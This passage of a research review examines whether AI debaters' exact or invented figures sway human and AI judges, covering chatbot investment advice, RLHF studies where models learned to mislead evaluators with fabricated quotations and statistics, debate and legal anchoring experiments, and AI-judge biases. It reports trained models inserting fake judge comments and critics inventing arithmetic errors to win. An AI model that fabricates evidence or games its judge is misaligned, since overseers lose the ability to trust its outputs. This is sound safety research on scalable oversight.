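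The chatbot's influence depended little on whether it was right. Investors followed it 87.2% of the time when it promoted the better provider and 65.6% of the time when it promoted the worse one. Without advice, they would have picked those providers 63.7% and 36.3% of the time. The chatbot's advice increased these rates by 0.79 and 0.75 standard deviations on the normal curve. Of the signal detection measures introduced earlier, sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 0.70 without advice to 0.73 with it, while the criterion (c) moved from 0 to −0.77, a strong lean towards whatever the chatbot promoted. If the chatbot were right exactly half the time, investors who used it would choose correctly 60.8% of the time, slightly less often than those without advice.

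Knowing of a possible conflict of interest did not protect people. Investors who learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, followed it just as often as those who did not. Being good at the task did not help much either. Among investors for whom B was the better choice, 87.7% picked it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted A.

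Greubel and colleagues designed the chatbot behind these large effects to use little arithmetic. They limited it to three short sentences and had it avoid calculations unless an investor asked for a simple one. It mentioned the providers' fees in 90.8% of conversations, but the investors already had those figures. The researchers also had a model record whether each conversation contained a relevant calculation and how sophisticated it was, but they do not report how often calculations appeared or whether they made the advice more successful. The experiment therefore shows that an AI advisor can sway a numerical decision with very brief arguments, but not whether calculations would have made it more persuasive.

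Human advisors who earned a commission for steering the investor were less effective than the chatbot. Investors picked the better provider 80.1% of the time when these advisors promoted it and 48.8% of the time when they promoted the other one. Differences in the types of argument did not explain the gap between AI and human advisors. Much of the gap disappeared after adjusting for GPT-5 mini's ratings of how persuasive each conversation was, but those ratings do not identify what made the advice work. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's messages, although ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results.

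### Training for approval

In some of these experiments, researchers told a model to invent evidence or promote a particular answer. A model might also learn to argue convincingly for wrong answers because its training rewards whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In another task, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

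During training, Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes for human ratings. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people tended to check programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

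| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 points more often. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and running slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

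In one example, the question was how redirecting funds would affect open-access journals. The untrained model gave a general argument for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with what looked like quotations, including an estimate that open access would add $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%, to Australia's GDP. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". But the two figures are inconsistent, because $25.8 million is 0.03% of $86 billion and Australia's economy was more than ten times that size. A judge could catch the error without reading the source, but would need to know roughly how large the economy is and think to do the division.

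The model already invented evidence before training. It had learned to write arguments by imitating those from Michael and colleagues' debates, where software ensured that quotations were genuine, and it may have learned to produce text that looked like quotations without any such check. Training made its inventions more relevant and more convincing. Wen and colleagues did not count how many of them contained figures, so the Australian estimate shows that training can lead to persuasive false statistics, but not how often. The reading model was also a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, far weaker than current systems.

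In later experiments from 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they selected replies directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a listener's opinion. At every turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. The share of inaccurate claims also rose by 2.2 points, although the method did not deliberately select for falsehoods.

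Training on persuasive conversations does not always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion did not reliably change. Accuracy fell when the reward model selected replies for their predicted persuasiveness, regardless of whether they were true.

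## Does an opposing debater cancel the effect?

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far heard only one side. A debate judge also hears an opponent, who wins by discrediting the other debater's case. If a debater invents a 4.3% drop in failures, the opponent can ask which log line supports it or point out that it contradicts something else the debater said.

However, a rebuttal only works if the judge believes it. A judge who can't see the log has only the debaters' conflicting claims, and an opponent can raise the same objection to a real figure. The rebuttal may also have to repeat the number, so the judge reads "4.3%" twice.

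How much an opponent helps depends on which figures they discredit. The swayed judge from the first section favours whichever debater gives an exact figure. Suppose that debaters who are right give real figures, debaters who are wrong invent theirs, and the judge ignores any figure that an opponent successfully challenges.

| Figures that the opponent discredits | Right debater with an exact figure wins | Wrong debater with an exact figure wins | Correct verdicts |
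|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 48% | 68% |
| Half of all figures | 77% | 39% | 69% |
| All figures | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 80% of invented and 20% of real figures | 81% | 34% | 74% |

An opponent who discredits every figure, real or invented, only brings the judge's accuracy back to its level in debates with round numbers. The judge can do better only by believing challenges to invented figures more often than challenges to real ones.

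### Detective stories with a known culprit

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether a rhetorical device can help a debater who has an opponent. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers were most inclined to think guilty. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a device. The culprit's accuser used it in eight of these, and the other side used it in the rest.

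The four devices were jargon, logical fallacies, extra length and what Liu and colleagues call anchoring. Their anchoring changed where in the argument a debater placed information that had already come up, and it did not involve numbers.

Each of 369 people read one debate and decided who was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for the right answer. Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of debates when using a device and about 41% when only the opponent used one.

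| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (placement of information) | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single device had a statistically significant effect, but only about 80 people read debates with each one, and a test found no sign that the four effects differed. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that presentation can sway debate judges, but weak evidence about jargon or length in particular. It did not test figures.

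Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six language models judged every version, and the researchers kept a version only if at least one model switched to the side with the device and none switched away. They had the rest rewritten. The 8.6 points therefore come from devices that had already swayed at least one model, and an average piece of jargon might have less effect. Training could select arguments in a similar way, since it reinforces whatever wins. But such selection can also favour versions that argue better. The longer versions, for instance, contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge could fairly take into account.

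The opponents in these debates never responded to the devices. When Liu and colleagues gave one side a device, they rewrote only that side's argument and rebuttal, and kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate. They also told the debaters not to invent facts, so there were no made-up claims to expose. The result suggests that merely having an opponent does not protect a judge, but an opponent who attacked the device might have reduced its effect.

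### Who spoke first, and who noticed

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. They therefore picked the first speaker almost as often when that speaker was wrong (59%) as when that speaker was right (63%). Each story had the same speaking order in all its versions, so the gap between 63% and 41% may partly reflect how hard the different stories were.

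Speaking first also helped debaters who used a device. They won 67% of debates when they spoke first and 50% when they spoke second, so second speakers needed a device to win half of their debates.

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed anything biased about the debate. Only 88 of them (30%) correctly identified the side with the device, and only 33 identified the device itself. The judges who identified the side had picked it 48% of the time, while the other judges had picked it 63% of the time. Noticing the device may have led them to discount it, but some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case.

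Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That is encouraging for debates where a figure can be traced to a log, although the gap may exist because more careful readers were more likely to mention physical evidence.

### Does debate still make judges more accurate?

In two other experiments, judges became more accurate after reading debates, but not after hearing from a single advisor. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether 121 claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the advisor and could cite scientific sources, and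 the judges could ask it questions. Carro and colleagues used claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and advisor.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
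| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 experiment shows most clearly what an opponent adds. Among judges who started with the right answer, 51% gave it up when a consultant argued for the wrong one, and among those who started with the wrong answer, 75% switched when the consultant argued for the right one.

Debate mainly prevented that damage. Rahman and colleagues grouped the judges by their initial confidence and counted how many correct answers became incorrect, whichever side the consultant took.

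| Confidence at the start | Right answers lost, debate | Right answers lost, consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

Debate reliably reduced how often judges abandoned correct answers, but the differences in how often they corrected wrong ones could all be due to chance. The opponent seems to have blocked much of the misleading persuasion without blocking the helpful kind. Judges with moderate confidence in a right answer still abandoned it a fifth of the time.

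Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 debates and 448 consultancies are less informative than they would be if every session had a different judge.

Debate also improved calibration, or how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to a single advisor. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

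Carro and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of five conditions, with 92 of the 507 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Because these judges started below 50%, even random answers after the debate would have raised their accuracy on average, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. But in another condition, 127 judges read debates and then discussed them in groups, and 63% were right before the discussion. Across the two conditions, about 61% of judges were right after reading a debate, which is unlikely to be luck.

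Judges also had some sense of when a debate had informed them. Among people who read debates alone or before a group discussion, those whose final confidence was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

Earlier experiments suggest that debate works best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues note that short debates without full access to the relevant information had failed to help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could read a story the judge couldn't. But judges find it harder to recognise an invented figure the more they depend on the debaters for information.

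### Panels and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. When they combined human judges' answers by majority vote, the groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these rates to 46% and 65%. Discussing the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, their accuracy rose only from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

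Reading debates made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon correct answers.

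Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate than small ones, and discussion could move judges toward the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. The copies had similar weaknesses, so an argument that misled one was likely to mislead the others. In panels that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time.

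### How debate can help and still reward a device

A debate can make judges more accurate and still favor whichever debater presents an argument more impressively. Suppose, for example, that the swayed judge would be right half the time without a debate. In debates where one side has an exact figure, and that side is right as often as it is wrong, the judge is right 68% of the time. Debate has raised the judge's accuracy by 18 points, but the exact figure has also raised its user's chance of winning, whether that debater is right or wrong.

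Measuring accuracy before and after a debate would reveal the first effect but not the second. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues controlled how the debaters presented their figures, so we can't tell from their results how much exact figures swayed the judges, if at all. A debater in training, however, responds only to its chance of winning. Debate could therefore be the best available procedure and still teach debaters to add false precision to their figures.

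An opponent could also cancel the advantage by giving exact figures too. If the two effects offset each other, the swayed judge is back to being right 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues never gave both sides a device, so they could not test whether such effects offset each other. An honest debater also has more to lose by copying. If the evidence supports only "about a third", the debater can either say so and face an opponent who claims 4.3%, or claim 31.7% without the evidence for it. Debaters on the right side would then also learn to state unsupported figures.

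### When the defence names its own figure

The nearest human parallel is a court, where the two sides often propose different numbers to the same judge or jury. A plaintiff's lawyer asks for a sum in damages, and the defence can propose a lower one, attack the demand or ignore it. Defence lawyers have often avoided proposing a lower sum because they feared jurors would take it as an admission of fault.

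One experiment compared all three replies by giving mock jurors a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for pain and suffering. The defence said any award should be no more than $50,000, called the demand outrageous, or did not mention it. The choice of reply made some difference against the $250,000 demand, but none was effective against the $5 million one. The lawyers' fear that proposing a figure makes jurors more likely to blame the defendant seems unfounded, since proposing $50,000 did not have that effect.

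Opposing figures came much closer to cancelling each other in an experiment on prison sentences. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter case, showed them the prosecution's and the defence's demands in one order or the other, and asked what sentence they would impose. All figures in the table are in months.

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first | Standard deviation, prosecution first | Standard deviation, defence first |
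|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 |

When the prosecution raised its demand by 48 months, the average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months. When the defence then lowered its own demand by 48 months, the average fell by 17 to 18 months, back to roughly where it began. Unlike in the detective debates, it made no difference who went first.

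However, individual sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. If the sentences followed a normal curve, the share above ten years would rise from about 2% with the closest demands to 13% with the most distant ones when the prosecution went first, and from 6% to 11% when the defence went first. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that the two figures mostly influenced different people. Some students stayed near the prosecution's demand and others near the defence's, so the effects cancelled out only in the average.

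That matters in a debate because a single judge gives the verdict. Suppose judges who would have guessed a 12% drop in failures hear 4.3% from one debater and 31.7% from the other, and each judge moves 40% of the way towards one of those figures. Those who follow the first debater end up at 8.9%, and those who follow the second at 19.9%. If the judges split evenly, their average is 14.4%, still above the 10% threshold. But half of them now put the drop below 10%, which none of them would have done before.

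The students may have had good reason to use the demands, since both came from legal professionals who knew the case. A judge in an AI debate has less reason to assume that both figures are reasonable, because a debater may be assigned a false answer.

Other evidence on opposing figures is mixed. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues compared legal experiments with and without an opposing figure. In experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations with an opposing figure and 0.63 without one. In experiments that compared a high anchor with a low one, the effect was larger with an opposing figure, at 1.18 versus 0.84, though this difference could be chance. Their analysis includes an experiment by Stein and Drouin (2018), in which the difference between high and low anchors was 0.25 standard deviations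 in the condition labelled "ignore", 0.21 in "identify" and 0.76 in "counter". This variation may also be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a counter-figure reliably weakens the original.

Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine, reports a more favourable result from a survey by the insurer Swiss Re. Respondents considered an injury from an exploding e-cigarette, for which the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $20 million. When the defence suggested $3 million, the average award was $3.8 million, 40% to 50% lower than without a reply. But 14% of respondents still awarded at least $10 million, while 40% expected less than $3 million, so here too people differed widely after hearing both figures. Swiss Re has a financial interest in lower awards and recommends that defence lawyers propose a figure early.

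The results may conflict partly because the gap between the two sides' figures varied. The defence's figure was about a sixth of the other side's in the most extreme sentencing condition and in the Swiss Re survey, but only a hundredth of the $5 million demand in the malpractice trial. A reply too far from the first figure may seem no more credible than that figure. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, and none varied how precise the figures were.

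A number can also influence people after the argument behind it has failed. Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Guthrie and colleagues (2000) in which a figure in a defendant's objection acted as an anchor even though the objection had no merit. A debater who shows that the reasoning behind "4.3%" is worthless may still leave the judge with a low estimate.

### From damages to a choice between two answers

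A debate verdict is more like a jury's decision on whether the defendant is liable than its decision on how much to award. In the malpractice experiment, jurors who heard the $5 million demand were slightly less likely to find the defendant liable, though the larger awards more than made up for this. A debater who gave a figure that seemed outrageous would lose credibility and receive no damages to make up for it. An ordinary-looking figure such as "4.3%" would probably not hurt the debater's credibility in this way.

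Explaining a figure may also help its user win. *Time is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017) studied per diem arguments, in which a lawyer puts a price on each day of suffering and multiplies it by the number of days. Some courts forbid these arguments because they supposedly exploit jurors' irrationality and inflate awards. The study found that they instead raised the plaintiff's chance of winning, perhaps because they explained where a large demand came from. In a debate, a short calculation might likewise make an exact figure more convincing, and an opponent would have to discredit both the calculation and the result. But the calculation would also give the opponent more to attack, particularly if one of its inputs could be checked against a verified quotation.

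### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet varied the precision of a figure in a debate and let the opponent respond. To find out whether an opponent cancels the effect, researchers would need to vary four things independently: which side is right, which side gives an exact figure, whether that figure is true, and whether the opponent may challenge it. With two options for each, that makes 16 conditions. Each debate would also need a second version, identical except that the exact figure is rounded.

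A figure, whether true or invented, can support a right or a wrong answer. The table gives examples for the question of whether a software change removes at least a tenth of failures.

| | The figure is true | The figure is invented |
|---|---|---|
| The debater is right | Failures fell by 31.7%, and the debater arguing yes quotes that figure. | Failures fell by 28%, and the debater arguing yes claims 31.7%. |
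| The debater is wrong | Failures fell by 31.7% overall but by 4.3% in one module, and the debater arguing no quotes only the 4.3%. | Failures fell by 31.7%, and the debater arguing no claims 4.3%. |

The opponent needs to deny a figure that is invented, and to give context for one that is true but misleading, such as the result for the other modules. Judges might be good at recognising one kind of reply and poor at recognising the other. The researchers would also need debates in which the right answer is no.

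The experiment would have to be large. Let n be the number of judges who see a debate in which one side has an exact figure. If verdicts are fairly evenly split, the standard error of Δ, the shift towards that side, is roughly

0.5 / √n

With 300 judges this gives 2.9 percentage points, which matches the width of Liu and colleagues' interval. Comparing debates with and without a challenge, with n judges in each group, raises the standard error to

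0.5 × √(2 / n)

Suppose that exact figures shift verdicts by 8.6 points, as the devices did in the detective debates. An experiment would then need about 1,060 judges, 530 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a challenge removes the whole effect. If a challenge removes only half of the effect, the total rises to about 4,240. Exact figures may well have a smaller effect than the devices, which researchers selected because they worked, and the experiment would then need even more judges.

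The opponent would have to see the figure before writing the rebuttal, which opponents in Liu and colleagues' debates did not. The opponent would also have to be free to challenge both true and invented figures. If challenges made invented figures lose much more of their persuasiveness than true ones, debate would be working as its designers hoped. An equal loss would mean that opponents were only teaching judges to ignore numbers. To test whether repeating the figure hurts the opponent's case, half of the rebuttals could repeat it and half could call it "that percentage".

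## Are AI judges swayed by figures too?

Some AI judges seem to give credit for figures, but the evidence comes from two experiments that also changed other things. In the experiment that included stronger models, extra figures and technical terms seldom changed those models' verdicts.

The question matters because AI models supply much of the feedback that other models learn from. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that developers use AI judges to reward models during training and to pick the best of several answers afterwards. An AI judge can decide every debate in a training run, so a debater has many chances to learn what persuades the judge.

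### How a small bias grows in training

Suppose a debater uses exact figures in a share p of its speeches, and the judge gives those speeches b more reward on average. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of using an exact figure, p / (1 − p), by e^(ηb), where η is the size of the training step. With η = 1 and b = 0.02, the number of rounds needed to raise the share from 5% to 95% is

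ln(19 × 19) / 0.02 ≈ 294

In this model, exact figures take over whatever the size of the bias, but with a bias a tenth as large they would take ten times as many rounds to do so. Real training could stop the process by penalising invented figures or ending early.

Small biases also matter more when the answers are similar in quality, because a slight preference for "4.3%" over "about 4%" could then decide the verdict. Answers are often this similar in training, where the judge compares several attempts by the same model. Feng and colleagues found that AI judges gave inconsistent verdicts about three times as often on such answers as on answers from models of very different ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

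### Taking the figures out of research abstracts

The most direct test of whether figures sway AI judges is a bachelor's thesis, *Surface or Substance?* (Al-Amodi, 2026). Al-Amodi asked GPT-4o-mini to score abstracts submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, from 1 to 100. In 36 abstracts that contained figures, Al-Amodi replaced the figures with words, so that a balanced accuracy of "86.6%±4.0%" became "high balanced accuracy". For another 27 abstracts without figures, the AI search tool Perplexity added some from the full papers, and Al-Amodi checked them. GPT-4o-mini scored each version three times.

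Removing the figures lowered scores by an average of 1.97 points out of 100, and adding figures raised them by 1.64. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for the rise is weaker. Changes of this size matter because GPT-4o-mini gave most abstracts similar scores, with a standard deviation of only 2.89 points across the 36 abstracts before the edits. If those scores followed a normal curve, losing 1.97 points would move an average abstract down to about the 25th percentile.

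The scores changed unevenly, which the average does not show. Judging from the reported test statistics, only about 15 of the 36 abstracts changed score, and those fell by nearly five points each. Scores fell no further for abstracts that lost many figures than for those that lost few. Al-Amodi concludes that GPT-4o-mini responds to whether an abstract contains figures, not to how many it contains, although an experiment this small could miss a moderate relationship.

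The edits removed information, though Al-Amodi considers the scientific content unchanged because the papers' methods and conclusions stayed the same. Someone who reads "high balanced accuracy" cannot tell whether it was 87% or 99%. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to rely only on what the abstract stated, so it may have been right to give the vaguer version a lower score. All the figures were real, so the experiment can't show whether false ones would have worked as well. It also didn't compare "86.6%" with "about 87%", which would have tested precision.

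Adding figures also made abstracts about 40 words longer, and GPT-4o-mini may prefer longer text or text written by another AI model, so Al-Amodi treats the 1.64 points as an upper limit. The abstracts that grew most did not gain the most points, but this does not rule out a bonus that all the lengthened abstracts received. Removing figures shortened abstracts by only two words on average, so length is unlikely to explain the drop.

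### When the worse answer has more detail

Other researchers usually study figures alongside other details. *OffsetBias* (2024) defines *concreteness bias* as a tendency to find answers more credible when they contain specific details, such as citations, numerical values and complex terms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that judges with this bias ignore whether the details are correct, which encourages models to invent them. *BiasScope* (2026) reports a similar preference for specific information in the very small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

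Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how often such details lead a judge to pick the worse of two answers. They started with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. An AI model then removed specific details from the better answer and added some to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. In their example, the worse answer states that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90". The researchers made similar pairs for citations, confident wording and length. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

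| Judge | Figures and technical terms | Citations | Confident wording | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| Auto-J-13B, a model trained to judge | 75.1% | 42.4% | 45.5% | 73.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 7.8% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
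| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, a reward model | 38.2% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 31.8% |

Only the first column of percentages involves figures, and there they are mixed with technical terms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed about five of its 287 correct verdicts in that test, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 109 of 240. The reward models, which turn an answer directly into a score, matter most for training because developers often use them to supply rewards. The seven tested changed between 7.8% and 38.2% of their correct verdicts.

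The rates for strong judges may be too low. Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had chosen, which left 362 of 500 pairs for this test. This filter removed pairs in which the rewriting made the worse answer better, but it also removed pairs in which the added details fooled Gemini, and those details may well fool other strong judges.

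Neither experiment included the leading models of late 2026, which are probably harder to sway than those in the table. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a related pattern in how judges respond to the order of two answers. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest judge and 12% to 15% for a group of stronger ones. The stronger judges were still biased, and in training they may also face debaters that are better at finding their weaknesses.

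### Citations, confidence and doubt

Several experiments have tested how AI judges respond to signs of authority, with conflicting results. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini judged answers with labels that identified the type of author but added no evidence or figures. They generally favoured answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other people, then AI models, then unknown authors. On one set of texts, swapping the "human" and "AI" labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 22%.

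Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that bad citations could lower an answer's score. They had six AI judges rate 50 good answers, and altered versions of them, on a scale of 1 to 10. Adding incorrect or irrelevant references lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94, while extra length lowered it only to 8.78. Factual errors lowered GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22.

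However, the researchers say they kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o had already given it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. Even if the scores are right, the results may not apply to a figure like 4.3%. A judge can detect an irrelevant reference or an answer that contradicts a fact it has learned, but an invented drop in failures is relevant to the question and contradicts nothing the judge has learned.

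Agarwal and Khanna's *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tested confident wording rather than figures. One AI debater explained the right answer neutrally, while another argued forcefully for a wrong one without expressing doubt. A judge then chose between them and rated its confidence. There were no rebuttals, and the same model played all three roles. The experiment covered five openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

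Their main measure gives more weight to mistakes that the judge makes confidently:

weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge gets one of four verdicts wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 in that verdict and 0.5 in each of the others, its confidence-weighted error rate is 0.9 / 2.4, or 37.5%, rather than 25%. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words.

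Agarwal and Khanna show that small AI judges can confidently choose a forceful falsehood over a neutral truth, but they don't show that the forceful style caused the mistakes. Their experiment always paired a forceful wrong answer with a neutral right one. Many of the wrong answers were also common misconceptions, such as the claim that sharks cannot get cancer, which a small model might believe anyway. To measure the effect of forceful style, the experiment would also need forceful truths and neutral falsehoods.

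AI judges may also penalise honest doubt more than people do. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. An honest debater who says "probably about a third" could then lose credit for "probably", even if the judge doesn't penalise "about a third". An experiment on figures should therefore keep the expressions of doubt the same in both versions.

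### What models learn when an AI judge rewards them

In their experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training in which the model received no criticism of its answers. The model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except that they trained one model directly on them for comparison.

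The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a small gain, but debate also made it last. Without a critic, the judge became more approving as training continued, even while the model's accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters most for tasks with no answer key, where developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

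Without a critic, the model learned to make wrong answers more convincing by using authoritative language, claiming that the problems were flawed, and adding comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers did not report whether the model used more figures or more precise ones.

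With a critic, most of these tricks disappeared, but the critic learned some of its own. It pointed out steps the solution had really skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguous wording. It did this even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received a higher reward for getting them rejected.

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem. In a version where it was instructed to mislead the judge, it also invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed it. An invented arithmetic error is similar to an invented figure, except that a better judge could expose it by redoing the sum.

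Letting the solution's author reply to the critic helped the weakened judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The model trained with these replies was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no replies. The author also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic, so the replies were not examples of good argument. Replies didn't help with the normal judge.

Debate does not always reduce this kind of exploitation. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the model solved more problems correctly, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. One key difference, they note, is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training.

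### When the judge stops checking

Elasky and colleagues tested how well AI judges could label answers right or wrong, without using the labels for training. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic also stated whether it agreed and why. The researchers tried five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

For three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's labels by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. That rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting right answers barely changed. The critics' own mistakes were also mostly accepting wrong answers rather than inventing objections.

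That last result differs from what Kenton and colleagues saw, probably because these critics had not trained against the judge and so had no chance to learn that bluffing works. This might also explain why the judges here reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without replies. Replies may become useful only after a critic has learned to make false objections.

Adding a critic did not help the other two pairs. The critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges checked less for themselves after reading the critic's view. In reviewed cases where gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, gave a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time without a critic and only 31% with one. With a critic, it often summarised the critic's view instead.

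This suggests one way an exact figure could mislead an AI judge that has no particular bias towards numbers. A judge that merely summarises the arguments would treat "4.3%" as a finding instead of looking for the log line to check it. But the judges in this experiment could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, unlike a judge that has never seen the log.

### Can an AI judge stand in for a person?

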